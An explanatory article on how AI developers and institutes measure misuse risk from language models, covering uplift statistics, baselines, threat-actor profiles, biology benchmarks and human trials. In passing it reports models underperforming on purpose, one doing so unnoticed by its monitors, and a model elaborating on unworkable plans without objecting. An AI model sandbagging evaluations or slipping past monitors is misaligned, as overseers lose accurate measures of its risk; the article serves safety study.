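# Empirical assessments of misuse risks from large language models

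## What a misuse assessment measures

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer technical questions, write prose and produce working software. Many of these abilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. An explanation that helps a student through a microbiology course, for example, might also help someone who wants to grow a pathogen. A misuse assessment estimates how much a model would help a person or group trying to cause harm. Developers assess their models before release, and government institutes, universities and specialist firms also carry out assessments. Most of this work concerns biological and chemical weapons, hacking, disinformation and fraud. Separate tests cover harm that arises from a model's own unintended behaviour.

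Assessing language models for misuse is a recent practice. In February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but held back the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It then published progressively larger versions over nine months, which it called a staged release. Weapons became a major concern in 2023. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) traces the question to a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which chatbots named candidate pandemic pathogens within an hour. A US executive order later that year called for evaluations of whether AI lowered the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Governments also began to test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*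 covers two years of work, from November 2023, on more than 30 systems, and the United States founded a similar institute.

### Capability, uplift and harm

When a model answers virology questions better than most virologists, testers learn about its capability, but not whether a person with little training would get further in a laboratory by using it. Even if that person did, actual harm would also require someone who wants to cause it, the necessary materials, and a failure of the defences in the way. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats a capability as neutral until an actor's intentions and actions make it a risk.

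A model's capability can far exceed what a user achieves with it, because the user has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and carry out the advice by hand. Chan and colleagues report that leading models have exceeded expert baselines (the scores of human specialists on the same tasks) in some computer-based biological work, while studies in physical laboratories find that hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier.

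Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend measuring it under three conditions: people working with a search engine and other ordinary tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Suppose people succeed 20 times in 100 without the model, the model alone succeeds 50 times, and people with the model succeed 40 times. The uplift ratio is 40/20, or 2. Vaccaro and colleagues also define a synergy ratio, which divides the result for people with the model by the higher of the other two results, here 40/50, or 0.8. The model doubles people's success rate, but they still succeed less often than the model does alone. An assessor who looked only at the model's score would overstate what these users can do today, though they might catch up with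 practice.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several incompatible uses of the word "uplift". Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, use it for any gain in human performance from AI. The UK institute uses it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for changes in a model's own performance from one version to the next, which concern the model's capability and involve no human participants.

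A measured uplift is not a probability of harm, and the UK AI Security Institute warns against reading its results as a forecast. In biology and chemistry, researchers usually cannot measure uplift on the task they worry about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, explains that such a study could breach national security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore often set "benign proxy tasks", such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking that a proxy predicts results on similar tasks with, for example, an R² above 0.25. R² is the share of variation that a prediction accounts for, so a proxy that only just passed would leave nearly three quarters unexplained.

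### Marginal risk and the choice of comparison

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, such as internet search, already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed the idea during a dispute over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Some researchers had shown that such models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens; others replied that the same information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues proposed that any claim about misuse should go through six steps:

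1. Name the threat and the actors behind it.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Give evidence of what the models add.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies against this list and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough to show an increase in risk, but not that the six were wrong.

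In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases themselves and reached opposite verdicts. They judged the added risk low for automated detection of software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for it and defenders could use models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image generators let non-experts do what used to take skill with photo-editing software, and defending against this looked hard. Such verdicts go out of date quickly. At the time, models completed just over 10% of the UK AI Security Institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks. By 2025 they completed half, and one model had managed tasks that typically require ten years' experience.

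The result of an assessment can depend on what the model is compared with. In a hypothetical test, 20 of 100 novices complete a task with a search engine and 24 complete it with a new model. Each of four successor models adds four more, until 40 succeed. The fifth model then adds 20 successes per hundred people compared with the search engine, but only four compared with the fourth model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a pre-AI baseline, which excludes modern AI systems, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. According to the same analysis, developers' safety policies do not consistently specify which baseline applies.

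There is a reasonable case for the post-AI baseline, because a company deciding on a release wants to know what that release would change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts an open model's added risk as minimal if the model only replicates abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. Some companies have gone further. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the policy research centre GovAI, describes provisions that let a company lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

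But in the example above, five small steps doubled the number of people who succeed, and no developer using a post-AI baseline had to report an increase of more than four. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to a frog in slowly heating water, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that total risk could grow exponentially. A post-AI figure describes only one release, so assessors need a fixed baseline to measure how much risk has accumulated.

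That kind of baseline is getting harder to construct. Participants in a control group can open a chatbot in another window, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this contamination among the main threats to a valid trial. Ordinary search engines now also show AI-written answers. If the model helps at all, such contamination raises the control group's score and makes the effect look smaller. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that most current evaluations still lack systematic comparison with any baseline.

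### Threat actors

A threat actor is a person, group or state that might attempt harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes actors by six attributes: skill with AI systems, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment and facilities, money, and time. Each attribute has tiers, which for money run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and for time from less than a day to more than six months. The attributes vary independently, so a small extremist cell may have little money or equipment but plenty of knowledge and time.

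The same model helps these actors differently. According to Chan and colleagues, a lone novice gains mainly information and troubleshooting, and is still limited by a lack of expertise and the difficulty of the physical work. An organised group can do more with the same information by pooling skills and equipment. Insiders already have legitimate access to a laboratory or network, so they can get past the checks that stop outsiders. A specialist gains speed and breadth more than new competence. States are already so capable that a model improves their abilities little in proportion, but because they have expert staff and advanced facilities, even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a continuing debate over whether AI mostly makes existing experts more efficient or mostly enables novices.

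A trial with novices cannot show how much a model would help a state programme, so some analysts assess different kinds of actor separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets up separate scenarios for attackers of different ability, including phishing by the least capable and ransomware attacks on small firms by a more capable group. For each scenario, it estimates the risk without AI and the risk if attackers make full use of AI.

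Developers are often less exact about who the malicious actor is. Zhang compared 12 companies' published safety policies as of April 2026. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, described a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and four described no actor. Even descriptions that seem similar can differ. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic relevant technical background, while G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, refers to an individual with only introductory biology experience. Two companies could therefore both report that a model gives beginners no significant help and be talking about different people.

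### The instruments

Three of the five main sources of evidence are benchmarks, uplift trials and simulated environments. A benchmark scores models on a fixed set of questions or tasks, often against an expert baseline. It is quick and repeatable, and it measures only capability. An uplift trial compares people who have a model with people who do not, ideally with participants randomly assigned to the two groups. In a simulated environment, the model has to take actions as well as answer questions. The usual example is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks.

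Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs play an adversary. Much of it targets safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusal, output filters and account bans. Only records of actual misuse show what real attackers do. These records come from security companies, incident reports and developers' monitoring of their own users.

All five kinds of evidence can mislead. Scores on benchmarks and in simulations depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability with prompts, tools and computing time, so a low score may reflect too little effort by the testers. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that red-team reports rarely include a comparison with what motivated people could do using conventional tools. Such reports can show that a model produces harmful material without showing that it adds anything to what people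 could already do. Trials are slow, and their participants may not resemble real attackers. Misuse records make it hard to identify causes. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that a rise in reported cyberattacks could come from AI assistance or from better detection. Developers still have to combine such evidence when they judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or restrict the model.

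### Three ways to state an effect

Suppose, as before, that 20 of 100 people succeed at a task without a model and 40 of another 100 succeed with it. Researchers can report this result in three ways. The terms come from medical statistics, where "risk" means the chance of the outcome, which here is success.

- The risk difference subtracts one success rate from the other: 40% − 20% = 20 percentage points.
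- The risk ratio divides one by the other: 40% / 20% = 2.0.
- The odds ratio does the same with odds, which are successes divided by failures: (40/60) / (20/80) = 2.67.

When success is rare, the odds ratio and the risk ratio nearly coincide. As success becomes common they part, and when the model helps, the odds ratio is the larger. This matters for reading published results. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with a group that had only the internet. That does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. The same odds ratio fits very different outcomes, depending on how the internet-only group did:

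| Success without the model | Success with it, at an odds ratio of 4.7 | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 15 points | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 34 points | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 32 points | 1.6 |

A risk ratio also doesn't show how large the risk is. A model that raises the success rate from one in a thousand to two in a thousand has a risk ratio of 2.0, the same as the model in the example, but a risk difference of 0.1 percentage points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because if heart attacks and shark attacks both became 5% more deadly, the heart attacks would account for nearly all the extra deaths.

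If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign that the model has made something newly possible, and would scrutinize it most closely. In a small trial, however, it can happen by chance. If a quarter of all novices could do the task unaided, a control group of ten would still contain no successes about one time in 18.

Every measure is less precise when the groups are small. With 100 people on each side, the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) around the 20-point difference runs from about 8 to 32 points. With ten on each side and the same success rates, it runs from roughly −19 to 59, which is compatible with a model that hinders people or one that helps them greatly. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists laboratory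 studies this small, with eight and ten participants.

Researchers disagree about whether to guard more against false alarms or missed dangers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the customary 0.05, which makes false alarms rarer. Vaccaro and colleagues keep 0.05 and ask for enough participants to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because they regard a missed danger as the worse error. With a fixed number of participants, a stricter threshold makes a real effect easier to miss, so "no significant uplift" from a small trial is weak evidence of safety. To support a claim of safety, Vaccaro and colleagues want an equivalence test, in which researchers name in advance the largest effect they would tolerate and then check whether the data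 rule out anything bigger.

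## Tests of biological and chemical knowledge and planning

Most assessments of biological and chemical risk begin with written questions, which testers can easily give to every new model. Fewer also include trials in which people answer questions or write plans with and without a model. By 2026, leading models outscored specialists on most of the question sets described here, and novices who used models did far better on written tasks than novices who only searched the internet. Trained biologists also did better with models. But in the trials that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran with biologists who had no weapons expertise, every plan still had serious flaws.

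### How a knowledge benchmark is built

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how academics and technical consultants developed it. They first worked out how an attacker might use a model, then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The first version had 4,157 questions and cost more than $200,000; a later version has 3,668.

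Because a public test of dangerous knowledge could help an attacker, the WMDP team wrote questions about knowledge that precedes the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it, and removed anything sensitive or subject to export controls. WMDP scores are therefore indirect evidence. Li and colleagues think low scores are more informative than high ones, because a model that does badly probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, while one that does well may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

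Low scores have become less reassuring since 2024. A model that can search the web doesn't need to remember the facts, and some models can underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could do badly on tests without its monitors noticing, when testers instructed it to. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and safety tests.)

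Each WMDP question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. LAB-Bench (Laurent et al., 2024) also uses multiple choice but is closer to daily research. Its questions cover reading the scientific literature, interpreting figures and tables, searching databases, working with DNA sequences and finding faults in laboratory protocols. Multiple choice makes these tasks easier. *LABBench2* (2026), a successor, asks for open answers and makes models find or open the relevant files. It reports drops in accuracy of 26% to 46% compared with the original.

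The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, covers the practical problems that arise when virology experiments go wrong. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that it has 279 questions, all written by experts, and that 172 of them need an image. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker scores only by picking every true statement and no false one. Expert virologists average about 22%.

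The scoring rule explains much of the specialists' low score. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time. If the judgements are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or 22%. A model that scores 58% would need to be right about 90% of the time on each statement. The model is still clearly better, but the 36-point gap in test scores corresponds to a gap of only about 16 points on single statements.

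An expert baseline also depends on who the experts are and how long they have. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used baselines from experts who spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. A virologist with a real problem would take longer and ask colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute has two private question sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. Its human scores, 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, come mostly from people with doctorates. But the Institute also admitted professionals with equivalent experience, and it gives the example of someone with four or more years in biosecurity policy, who may know little about laboratory technique.

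Most large sets of open-ended questions use another language model to grade the answers. The Institute says that checking these graders is a significant part of its current work. Anthropic plans to stop using an automated test of DNA design because the scoring could reject valid designs and pass others that would not work biologically.

Testers also count attempts differently. The UK Institute usually runs each task ten times. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o on laboratory troubleshooting in 2024, it scored the consensus of ten answers. For Claude Mythos Preview, an advanced model from April 2026, Anthropic reported the highest score among several versions of the model. The highest score is never lower than the average, and a consensus usually scores better than a single attempt, so differences between organisations' figures may reflect their counting rules rather than the models' abilities.

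Test-writers keep many questions private, partly because the questions might teach readers something dangerous and partly because models can learn published answers in training and people can look them up. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the benchmarks early. Keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from checking whether a question is sound or its official answer correct.

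Developers could make up for some of this by describing their tests in detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' spring 2025 reports with a reporting standard called STREAM. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23.

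### Scores against experts

In the UK Institute's tests, models first beat experts on the biology questions in early 2024, on troubleshooting in mid-2024, and on troubleshooting from photographs of, for example, equipment or bacterial colonies in mid-2025. Götting and colleagues found that the best model of early 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the VCT, even on questions in each expert's own speciality.

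| Test | Experts | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22% | 58% (Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026) |
| UK Institute, biology questions | 38% | about 61% (best model by late 2025) |
| UK Institute, biology troubleshooting | 44% | just over 80% (best model by late 2025) |
| OpenAI's test with LAB-Bench protocol questions | 54% | 44% (GPT-5.3 Codex, 2026) |

The two UK model scores in the table follow from the Institute's relative figures. The Institute reports that models exceed the biology baseline of 38% by up to 60%, which means they score up to 1.6 times 38%, or about 61% of the marks. A reader could easily mistake "60% better" for a much larger difference.

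OpenAI and the UK both tested how well models find faults in experiments, but their results disagree. Models beat experts by a wide margin on one test and trail them on the other. The tests differ in their questions, experts and graders, and the published results don't show which of these differences explains the disagreement. Anyone claiming that models now troubleshoot better than specialists therefore needs to say which test they mean.

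The newest VCT scores are also close together. In the April 2026 system card, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48% and Mythos Preview 57%. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from about September, Anthropic reports 55% for Claude Opus 5, 59% for Mythos 5 and 58% for Mythos 5.1, using updated test software. Under the old software, Opus 5 had scored 59%, ahead of Mythos 5 at 56%. Since updating the software reversed their order, differences of three or four points on this test mean little.

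All of these scores are more than double the expert average, which is the level Anthropic treats as notable. Two longer automated tasks, in which a model has to work through the design stages of a complex virology project, also leave little room for higher scores. Against Anthropic's threshold of 0.80, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, and the later Mythos 5.1 0.81 and 0.87. The company has dropped several tests from its reports because Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached their ceiling. Once every new model passes a threshold, passing it no longer helps distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones, and assessments have to rely more on trials with people.

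### The first planning trials

Two organisations published trials in early 2024, and both found no statistically significant effect of model access. At RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked 36 people, a mixture of experts, students and novices, to plan a biological attack on paper. They worked in teams of three, some with only the internet and others also with one of two language models. Judges scored how viable the plans were. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was significant. The twelve teams were split across three conditions, so each average came from about four plans and the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

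OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with some training in biology. It assigned people in each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, then graded their answers to questions about creating a biological threat on a ten-point scale. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI did not find these gains statistically significant.

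All four differences favoured the model, however, and a trial of this size would often miss a real effect. With 25 people in each group, a conventional test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which most fields consider large. The two trials are good evidence that the models of 2023 did not transform people's ability to plan an attack, but they do not rule out a smaller benefit. Their results also do not apply to the far stronger models available now.

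### Novices with several models

Participants in the trial by Zhang and colleagues spent far more time on far more questions. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had no scientific background and answered written questions over two months, using the internet alone for some tasks and the internet with models for others. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and each typically did one long coding task in one of the two conditions. Those with models could consult several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the trial, Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

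Novices with models did better than novices with the internet alone on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the VCT they scored 27.7%, while the internet-only group scored 5.1%, not far above the score expected from guessing. On a similar test about handling human pathogens, the scores were 41.3% and 10.4%. The exception was a long virology exercise, where the internet-only group scored 58.2% and the group with models scored 53.4%, which the researchers treat as no difference. For that exercise, they gave every participant the scientific paper that contained most of the answer, so participants didn't have to find it, and a model might have helped most with finding it.

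The abstract gives the overall effect as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but the body of the paper labels the same interval as an odds ratio. The adjusted accuracies in that passage rise from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise 5% to 18%, so the figures are consistent if 4.16 is the odds ratio. The ends of the interval would raise 5% to about 12% and 27%. The model made a large difference by any of these measures, but describing the effect as 4.16 times more accurate overstates it somewhat.

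Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. Experts scored 22.2% on the VCT and 31.0% on the human pathogen test, both below the novices with models. Experts scored higher on a molecular biology test, with 32.5% against 25.3%. But the novices could spend up to 90 minutes on each of these questions, while the experts had at most 30 minutes and no models. The comparison therefore supports the conclusion that a novice with a model and plenty of time can answer these questions as well as an expert who answers quickly and unaided.

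The models usually scored even higher on their own than the novices did using them. On the molecular biology test they scored 49.2% alone, nearly twice the score of novices using them, and on LAB-Bench they scored 60.5% against 42.2%. The participants' notes may explain the gap. Most participants tried to verify what a model told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so novices might close some of the gap by relying on them more. Participants also misjudged their own answers. Those with models were right about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident.

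Several features of the design limit what can be concluded from the results. The same ten people produced all the written answers, so the hundreds of responses cover the questions well but represent few novices. Some participants had experience of testing language models or writing prompts, which an ordinary beginner would lack. Most of the written-task staff were paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. The researchers point out that this gave staff little reason to cheat by using a model in the internet-only condition, but it also gave them little reason to persist with a frustrating search.

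### Writing a protocol, and what 4.7 means

The UK AI Security Institute separately tested whether models could write full instructions for an experiment, which is harder than answering a question. Models first produced feasible protocols for dual-use biology in late 2024. The Institute scores each protocol from 1 to 10 with the help of language-model graders, and a score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. The Institute had some of the protocols checked in a physical laboratory to see whether the scores were valid.

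In the Institute's trial with people, non-experts with leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Even the lower end would be a substantial effect.

The news site Transformer reported in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* that models made success "almost five times more likely", which treats the odds ratio as a risk ratio. The Institute's report doesn't give the two success rates behind the odds ratio, but if 20% of the internet-only group succeeded, then 54% of the group with a model did, or 2.7 times the internet-only rate. On the same assumption, the interval for the model group's success rate runs from 41% to 66%, or from about 2.1 to 3.3 times the internet-only rate.

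"Almost five times" would be right only if hardly anyone succeeded without a model. Even a ratio of 4.5 requires that no more than about 1% of the internet-only group wrote a feasible protocol. This is possible for a hard task, but the published figures don't show it. The article also says the Institute tested this capability in a real laboratory. The laboratory work confirmed that certain protocols were feasible, whereas the 4.7 figure measures how well people wrote them. Carrying out a protocol by hand is a separate skill, and trials of it have found much smaller effects.

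### Trials with trained biologists

Anthropic has run the longest published series of planning trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises an early design, in which groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. They used either basic internet resources or a version of Claude whose safeguards Anthropic had removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 showed notable uplift, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Opus 4.

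By 2026 Anthropic had moved on to testing people with doctorates in biology but no background in weapons or biodefence. For Mythos Preview, it asked them to write a complete protocol for a difficult but already published virology procedure, with 16 hours of working time. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview without its usual refusals. Mythos Preview also wrote five protocols on its own, using a set of software tools. Graders used a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure.

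Protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those from the internet-only group, earning an average of 64% of the points against 37%. They had a mean of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. The model working alone averaged 4.0, about the same as the biologists who used it. As with the novices, human involvement added little to what the model could do, though five runs are too few to be sure.

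Nobody in any group wrote a protocol without a critical failure, and the best protocol had two. Since one critical failure is enough to make a protocol fail, the success rate was zero with and without the model. That result matters more for risk than the average number of failures, although the falling number of failures does suggest that people are getting closer to a working protocol. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would treat an average below 1.8 as notable, and it adds that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out.

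These groups are small enough that chance and circumstances can affect the results. Biologists using Opus 4.6 made more critical failures than those using the older Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial, 6.6 compared with 5.6. It would be surprising if the newer model were really worse. The earlier group had four days to use its 16 hours, while the later group had three, which may explain part of the difference. With ten people in each group, a few weak participants could explain the rest.

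In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to construct a scenario for a catastrophic biological event, and outside experts graded the results. No plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. The graders noticed that when a participant proposed an unworkable idea, the model often elaborated on it without objecting. Anthropic compared the outcome with results from earlier models, but the trial had no comparison group that used only the internet. It can therefore show whether plans are getting better from one model to the next, but it can't isolate what the model contributed.

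Specialists in virology and weapons defence have tested the same models by trying to plan with them. They rate the help on a scale from 0, no better than textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, comparable to a world-leading expert. The median for Mythos Preview was 2, which means that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Nobody gave it a 4. Several testers found it most helpful in the areas they knew least about. One suggested that it might only seem more helpful there because people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field.

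These experts could usually produce a largely feasible scenario, but they could have done so without a model, so Anthropic relies mainly on their ratings of how much the model helped. These ratings can vary widely. Of three chemistry experts who assessed Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third scored it 0.

The same Anthropic system card describes a defensive exercise, which avoids the legal and ethical limits on weapons research. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would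 have been impossible without the model, but the exercise didn't test this because every team had one. The results still suggest that general training in biology plus a strong model can replace much of a specialist's knowledge, at least in planning.

Anthropic has become less confident in its judgements. In June 2026 it concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, urges the company to expand its trials with people, develop new tests with third parties and commission independent risk assessments. The case for more participants is strong, because the trial groups had only six to twelve people.

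### Whether refusals hid an effect

One objection to the null results of 2024 is that the models refused to answer. A model that can give dangerous information but refuses to will look harmless in a trial. An attacker who gets past the refusals, or who uses an open-weight model without them, will get more help than the trial measured.

Safeguards may partly explain the RAND trial's results, since its teams used models with safeguards in place and participants reported that refusals got in their way. Safeguards don't explain the results for OpenAI's experts, who used a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly, yet whose gains were not statistically significant. The small sample and the limits of GPT-4 are better explanations for those results.

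OpenAI's next trial could separate the effect of refusals from the model's capability. It randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet, the ordinary GPT-4o, or a research-only version trained to respond without refusing. Comparing the two GPT-4o groups measures how much refusals reduce the model's usefulness, while comparing the internet group with the research-only group measures how much the model can help when it doesn't refuse. OpenAI rated the model's biological risk as low.

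By 2025 refusals seem to have troubled novices less. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting round safeguards. This is limited evidence, because it relies on what participants happened to mention in written comments, which a language model then sorted into categories. The sorting also recorded 22% of participants in the internet-only condition as mentioning a model's refusal, although they had no model to use, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

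Refusals lower the scores of models tested alone. In the long virology exercise, two of the four models refused most or all of the questions, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. The average therefore understates the models' knowledge.

In its 2026 trials, Anthropic removed refusals as far as possible and found larger effects than the trials of 2024 had. The models had also improved greatly in the meantime, so this does not prove that refusals had hidden an effect earlier. Anthropic found that even without safeguards, Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small share of biology tasks, but the company did not think this changed its conclusions.

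## Trials in a physical laboratory

Every trial described so far ended with an answer or a plan on paper. Far fewer trials have asked beginners to do the laboratory work themselves. In 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, reported a pilot with ten people. That summer, Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran an eight-week trial with 153 people. In the larger trial, people with language models were no more likely to finish the main set of tasks than people with only the internet, though they tended to get further through the individual steps.

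### Why written tests may miss practical skill

A test question supplies the relevant facts, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it to the model. In their report on the Active Site trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note that experts write most benchmark questions and use technical terms that a novice may not know.

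Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. Examples include judging by eye whether cells are healthy and handling samples without contaminating them. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, because people learn it by failing repeatedly alongside someone experienced. University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI enabled biological threats* describes the move from design to the physical world as "a significant pinch point" in developing a weapon. If that is right, a model could double a novice's score on a written test but barely change what the novice can make.

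### A pilot with ten people

The Los Alamos team recruited ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle biological or chemical materials. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. Each person had up to two attempts to make common laboratory bacteria produce a harmless protein, a process that takes about three days.

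On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in four. After the second attempt, four people with ChatGPT had finished and three without. A chemical analysis confirmed the intended product for three people with ChatGPT and two without. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so the pilot is weak evidence of how beginners would do alone.

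The staff learned more from watching the volunteers. Early sessions used a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech, and its instructions often included pressing a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but its long answers slowed people down. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends that future studies focus on recording where and why people go wrong. It rejects significance testing for such studies because participants vary so much and the outcomes are hard to measure. That is reasonable for a pilot, but deciding whether a model adds risk also requires knowing roughly how large its effect is, which takes a comparison of much larger groups.

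### How the Active Site trial worked

Active Site recruited adults from the Boston area with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Active Site gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, so they had to find methods themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

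The trial had five tasks. Three formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Together they resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small amounts of liquid and a test of measuring RNA. Before the trial began, Active Site registered the main outcome, the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

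An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the group with models and 76 to the internet group, using a public source of random numbers so that others could audit the draw. The participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who assessed their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code numbers and mixed those from both groups before testing.

The internet group could use search engines, videos and scientific papers. Active Site blocked language models, including AI-written search summaries, on the devices and the network. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them, and they could not use email or messaging to ask for help. The other group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous content. Everyone took a four-hour course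 in using models before the random assignment. In an exit survey, four people in the internet group reported occasionally using AI for help with the study. Leaving them out of the analysis did not change any of the conclusions.

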